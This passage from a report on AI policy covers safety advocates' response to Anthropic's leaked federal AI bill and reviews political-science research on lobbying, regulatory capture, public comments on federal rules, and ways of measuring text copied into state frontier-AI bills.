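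The rules for evaluators were the easiest part of the draft to criticize because they left out the licensing and the public or pooled funding that Anthropic had proposed in June. Illinois already requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, so the draft would have replaced a state standard for evaluators with a weaker federal one.

Anthropic had a better case on blocking models, because the Pentagon had banned the company in February and the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considered Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write rules. He said limiting those powers might make sense to someone who did not trust the executive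 branch to use them responsibly. He also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred its rules on auditors' access to information. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, objected that the draft defined frontier models so broadly that it would harm startups.

This is an unusually clear example of safety advocates influencing a company's text. They objected in public, and within two days the company admitted a fault and said what it would revise. Cimino's account is credible because the admission was embarrassing. But he had only promised changes, and Anthropic had not released a revised bill by 22 October. The advocates could also compare the draft with Anthropic's own proposals because the company had publicly committed itself to stronger rules, an advantage they lack with most trade associations.

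## What research on lobbying shows about influence on legal text

Safety advocates publicly objected to Anthropic's leaked federal bill, and the company publicly promised revisions within two days. Claims about who changed a state bill usually rest on less evidence. Showing that a request changed a law requires a known request, a matching change in the text, and a reason to think the change would not have happened anyway. Political scientists have worked on this problem for about three decades, mostly by studying federal agency rules.

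### Three things to prove

A match between a group's request and a bill's text is useful evidence of influence only if the two could have failed to match. A distinctive request, such as Anthropic's $10 million fine-tuning threshold, is therefore stronger evidence than a vague one. Researchers also need to know what the group actually requested, which may differ from what it published.

The hardest part of establishing influence is showing that the change would not have happened anyway. Even the strongest of the four grades of evidence, a documented request followed by matching text, does not show this. Researchers cannot observe the same legislative session without the request, so they look for comparisons. They can check whether clauses that drew complaints changed more often than clauses nobody mentioned, or whether texts changed more when only one side lobbied.

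Counting lobbyists' successes is not enough to measure their influence. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns aimed at federal agencies, sorts lobbyists into coalitions and records whether each coalition got the outcome it sought in a random sample of rules. But a coalition that lobbies only when it expects to win will succeed often without changing anything. A group that loses may still have prevented a worse result, which no comparison of texts will reveal.

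### Regulatory capture

People who accuse the AI industry of writing its own laws are often alleging regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company that persuades a legislator to fix a bad clause has influenced the law without capturing it, and a bad law that industry did not cause is not capture either.

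The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on Stigler to argue against most new technology-specific laws, because he expects companies like Google to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather leave AI to general law, such as the law on fraud and injuries.

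In Stigler's version of regulatory capture, established companies want strict rules that keep newcomers out. Later researchers also count rules that are too weak. State AI bills have drawn both accusations, the first over OpenAI's 2026 request for stricter rules and the second over New York's weakened law. If strict and lenient rules can both be evidence of capture, an accuser needs an independent idea of what a good rule looks like. People who work on AI policy don't agree on one. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews.

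The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule that matches one group's preferences is not by itself proof of capture, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) report in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. The group may have had no effect, or others may have wanted the same rule for better reasons. For example, a narrow definition of a reportable incident suits developers, but California's academic advisers also recommended starting with one.

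Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) make a stronger accusation in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, describing AI companies' control of narrative and regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law. Wei and colleagues are more cautious, writing that accusations of capture can be premature while regulation is still being debated.

### Interviews about the AI industry

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts because most information about industry influence isn't public. They held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

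The interviewer showed them a table of ways in which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

| Channel | Meaning | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, social events, briefings and lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting research and researchers | 10 |
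| Information management | Withholding some facts and publicizing others | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers' deference to technical experts or famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policymakers through press coverage | 7 |

Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts important at the time, though one of them mentioned a 2023 announcement by Andreessen Horowitz that it would fund candidates who shared its views. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that block competitors. Only three interviewees raised the concern about strict rules, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost billions of dollars.

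These counts show what informed people considered important, not how much any channel changed a law. The table of channels may have prompted some answers. The interviews also ended in the month that Wiener introduced SB 1047, so they cannot explain any later amendments.

Agenda-setting still matters for the state bills because this influence may never appear as a request. Some interviewees said that when companies publish safety policies, as Anthropic did in 2023, they set the starting point for regulation. SB 53 later made similar policies compulsory. If a company's practice is already in the first draft, comparing that draft with the final law will not reveal the company's influence. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful, and voluntary policies did give legislators something tested to build on.

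A less flattering explanation, from a former congressional staffer, is that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

### Comments on federal rules

Federal rules are easier to study than state bills. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and then publishes a final rule. Researchers therefore have both versions of the rule and a large collection of dated requests for changes.

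*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not, and that business influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage. However, the sample was small, and none of the rules dealt with modern AI. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that attention from Congress constrained interest groups' influence.

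Success also varies with the type of request. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of rules with large economic effects, finds that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer language alone succeeded more than half the time, while requests for changes of substance succeeded significantly less often. A lobbyist who asks mostly for clarifications could therefore have a high success rate.

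#### Being mentioned and being heeded

Love (2026), in the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, distinguishes between whether an agency mentions a comment and whether it acts on it. He studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and tracked changes in the binding provisions, excluding the introductions in which agencies explain themselves. About two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court.

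This result is a reason for caution when officials credit a group. If they say only that they considered its views, that is not evidence that the group changed anything. The remaining third of the citations in Love's study do not all prove influence either, because an agency may cite a comment to support a change it had already decided to make.

#### Changes that nobody asked for

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, come closest to measuring how often text changes even without lobbying. They collected 70,075 comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency rules and divided the rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor emissions. They used software, including language models, to match comments to obligations and record whether each obligation changed. They could verify 12,243 obligations, which came from 29 of the rules.

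Obligations changed 69.0 percent of the time when at least five commenters addressed them and 51.5 percent of the time otherwise. This gap of 17.5 percentage points may not reflect influence, because when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the association was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Some rules may both attract more comments and change more. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

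Counting the requests that a lobbying group won can overstate its influence, because some of the text might have changed anyway. Suppose a trade association asks an agency to revise ten obligations, and seven of them change. If about half would probably have changed with little attention from anyone, the seven changes are weaker evidence of the association's influence. Similarly, Anthropic got all or part of what it wanted on 12 of its 16 requests about SB 1047, but that figure alone does not show how often clauses changed when the company had not mentioned them.

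Fan and Yao also found that obligations changed about as often when a commenter opposed them (62.3 percent) as when a commenter supported them (68.3 percent). They take this as evidence against the idea that agencies simply add up support and opposition. It is weaker evidence against influence in general, because they measured whether an obligation changed but not whether it changed in the direction the commenter wanted. The two rates could be similar even if agencies weakened the obligations that commenters opposed and strengthened the ones they supported.

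#### Lobbying at the last stage

Before an agency issues an important rule, a White House office called OIRA reviews the draft, and interest groups can lobby during the review. Haeder and Yackee's *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, more lobbying was associated with more extensive substantive changes. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied. Haeder and Yackee did not find the same pattern for public interest groups, but those groups lobbied alone in only a handful of cases.

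*OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) argues that it is somewhat safer to attribute a sudden change to lobbyists when it comes late in the process. By then the president and OIRA have had many chances to shape the draft, so the change is less likely to reflect what they wanted all along.

This reasoning does not apply well to the state bills, because requests cluster at the end of a session and a late change may reflect the governor's own preferences, as may have happened in New York.

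### The evidence that companies supply

Companies know more about their models than officials do and might use that advantage to overwhelm regulators with technical material. Researchers call this information capture. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in 40 federal dockets on AI, the public files in which agencies collect comments. They began with 13,698 comments and removed very short submissions, copies from mass campaigns and unreadable files, which left 2,664. They tested a language model on documents they had annotated by hand, then used it to find every source the comments cited.

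Businesses submitted the most comments, 709, but cited relatively little. The table compares the number of citations expected in a comment from each group with the number expected in a business comment of the same length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times |
| Civil society organizations | 2.32 times |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times |
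| Individuals | 0.62 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. They cited 83 percent fewer research articles than websites and 94 percent fewer legal sources. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies describe their experience and leave the legal case to their associations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture. They note that the AI industry has a large advantage in other channels, including lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. They also see a conflict between companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" and how little evidence those companies cite. The criticism is fair, but a citation count is a crude measure. Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, for example, argued partly from the company's own experience, which needed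 no citation.

The study also found that self-citation was common in every group. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organization's work at least once, and 38 of them made 55 percent of these citations. The 38 included companies as well as universities, civil society groups and trade associations.

Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the evidence changed a rule, because many of the dockets had not led to a regulation.

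### Measuring copied text

Investigators can also compare a bill with an earlier law or a lobbyist's draft and count the words they share. Consider two invented clauses:

- State A's law: "An operator shall report an outage to the department within ten days of discovering it."
- State B's bill: "An operator shall report an outage to the department within two days of discovering it."

Each clause has 15 words and therefore 13 sequences of three consecutive words, from "an operator shall" to "of discovering it". The clauses differ only in the eleventh word, which appears in three of the sequences ("department within ten", "within ten days" and "ten days of"), so the other ten sequences are identical.

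Overlap = 10 shared sequences ÷ 13 sequences in State B's clause = 77 percent.

An overlap figure means little unless the investigator says how they calculated it, because the result depends on the method. The clauses share 6 of 11 five-word sequences, or 55 percent. Dividing the ten shared three-word sequences by the 16 different ones in the two clauses combined gives 62.5 percent.

Each of these figures shows that the clauses are similar, but the similarity could have arisen in several ways. The table lists some possible explanations, with the further evidence that would support each.

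| Possible history | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| State B's drafters copied State A's law on their own initiative | Staff notes or interviews describe the choice |
| A company asked State B to match State A | A dated request comes before the clause |
| Both states copied an older text | The older text contains the same words, preferably with the same odd phrase or mistake |
| Both states used standard legal language | The same phrases appear in unrelated laws |

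The 95 percent match between California's text and the parts that New York borrowed likewise shows copying, but not who wanted it.

Two texts can also overlap heavily and still differ in the words that people fought over. In the invented clauses, most of the lobbying would probably have been about "ten" and "two", the only words that differ. SB 53 limited reports of stolen model weights to thefts that cause death or injury, and the few words that did so would barely change a similarity score.

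Fan and Yao found this weakness in their own software, which used text similarity to separate editorial changes from substantive ones. They had people judge the same obligations without seeing the software's answers. The software was unreliable at making that distinction, so someone still has to read the clauses and work out what each one requires.

### From agencies to state legislatures

Most of this research concerns federal agencies, which work under rules that do not bind state legislators. Levin (2025) describes how the Supreme Court came to treat an agency's obligation to consider and respond to comments as a procedural duty under federal law. State legislators have no such duty and can ignore a letter or copy a paragraph from it without saying so. Love's study found that official acknowledgment often exaggerated a commenter's influence. When legislators don't acknowledge the letters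 they used, readers could just as easily miss that influence.

Legislators also respond to different pressures than agencies do. An agency has to stay within the law Congress gave it and defend its reasons in court. A legislator needs votes for the bill and usually wants to be re-elected, so threats, endorsements and campaign money may matter more than the quality of a comment. The findings about business influence on agencies may therefore understate or overstate business influence in a statehouse.

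Hall and Miler ask why members of Congress intervene in agency decisions when doing so takes a lot of effort and brings them little reward. Building on an earlier model of lobbying, they argue that lobbyists "subsidize" the work. A lobbyist who mainly supplies facts, drafts and staff time to a legislator who already shares the lobbyist's goal helps the legislator get more done without changing what the legislator wants.

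This theory fits Wiener and the groups that sponsored SB 53, since he already wanted safety protocols and incident reports. To judge the sponsors' influence on a clause, it is better to ask whether his office would have produced the same clause without their help. Asking whether he would have wanted the clause anyway leaves out whatever they contributed by helping to write it.

None of these studies examined the state frontier AI bills. Only three states have enacted such a law, too few for the statistical methods that researchers use on hundreds of federal rules. A researcher could get more cases by dividing each bill into separate duties, as Fan and Yao did. The researcher could then record every public request about each duty, including failed ones, but would still miss private requests.
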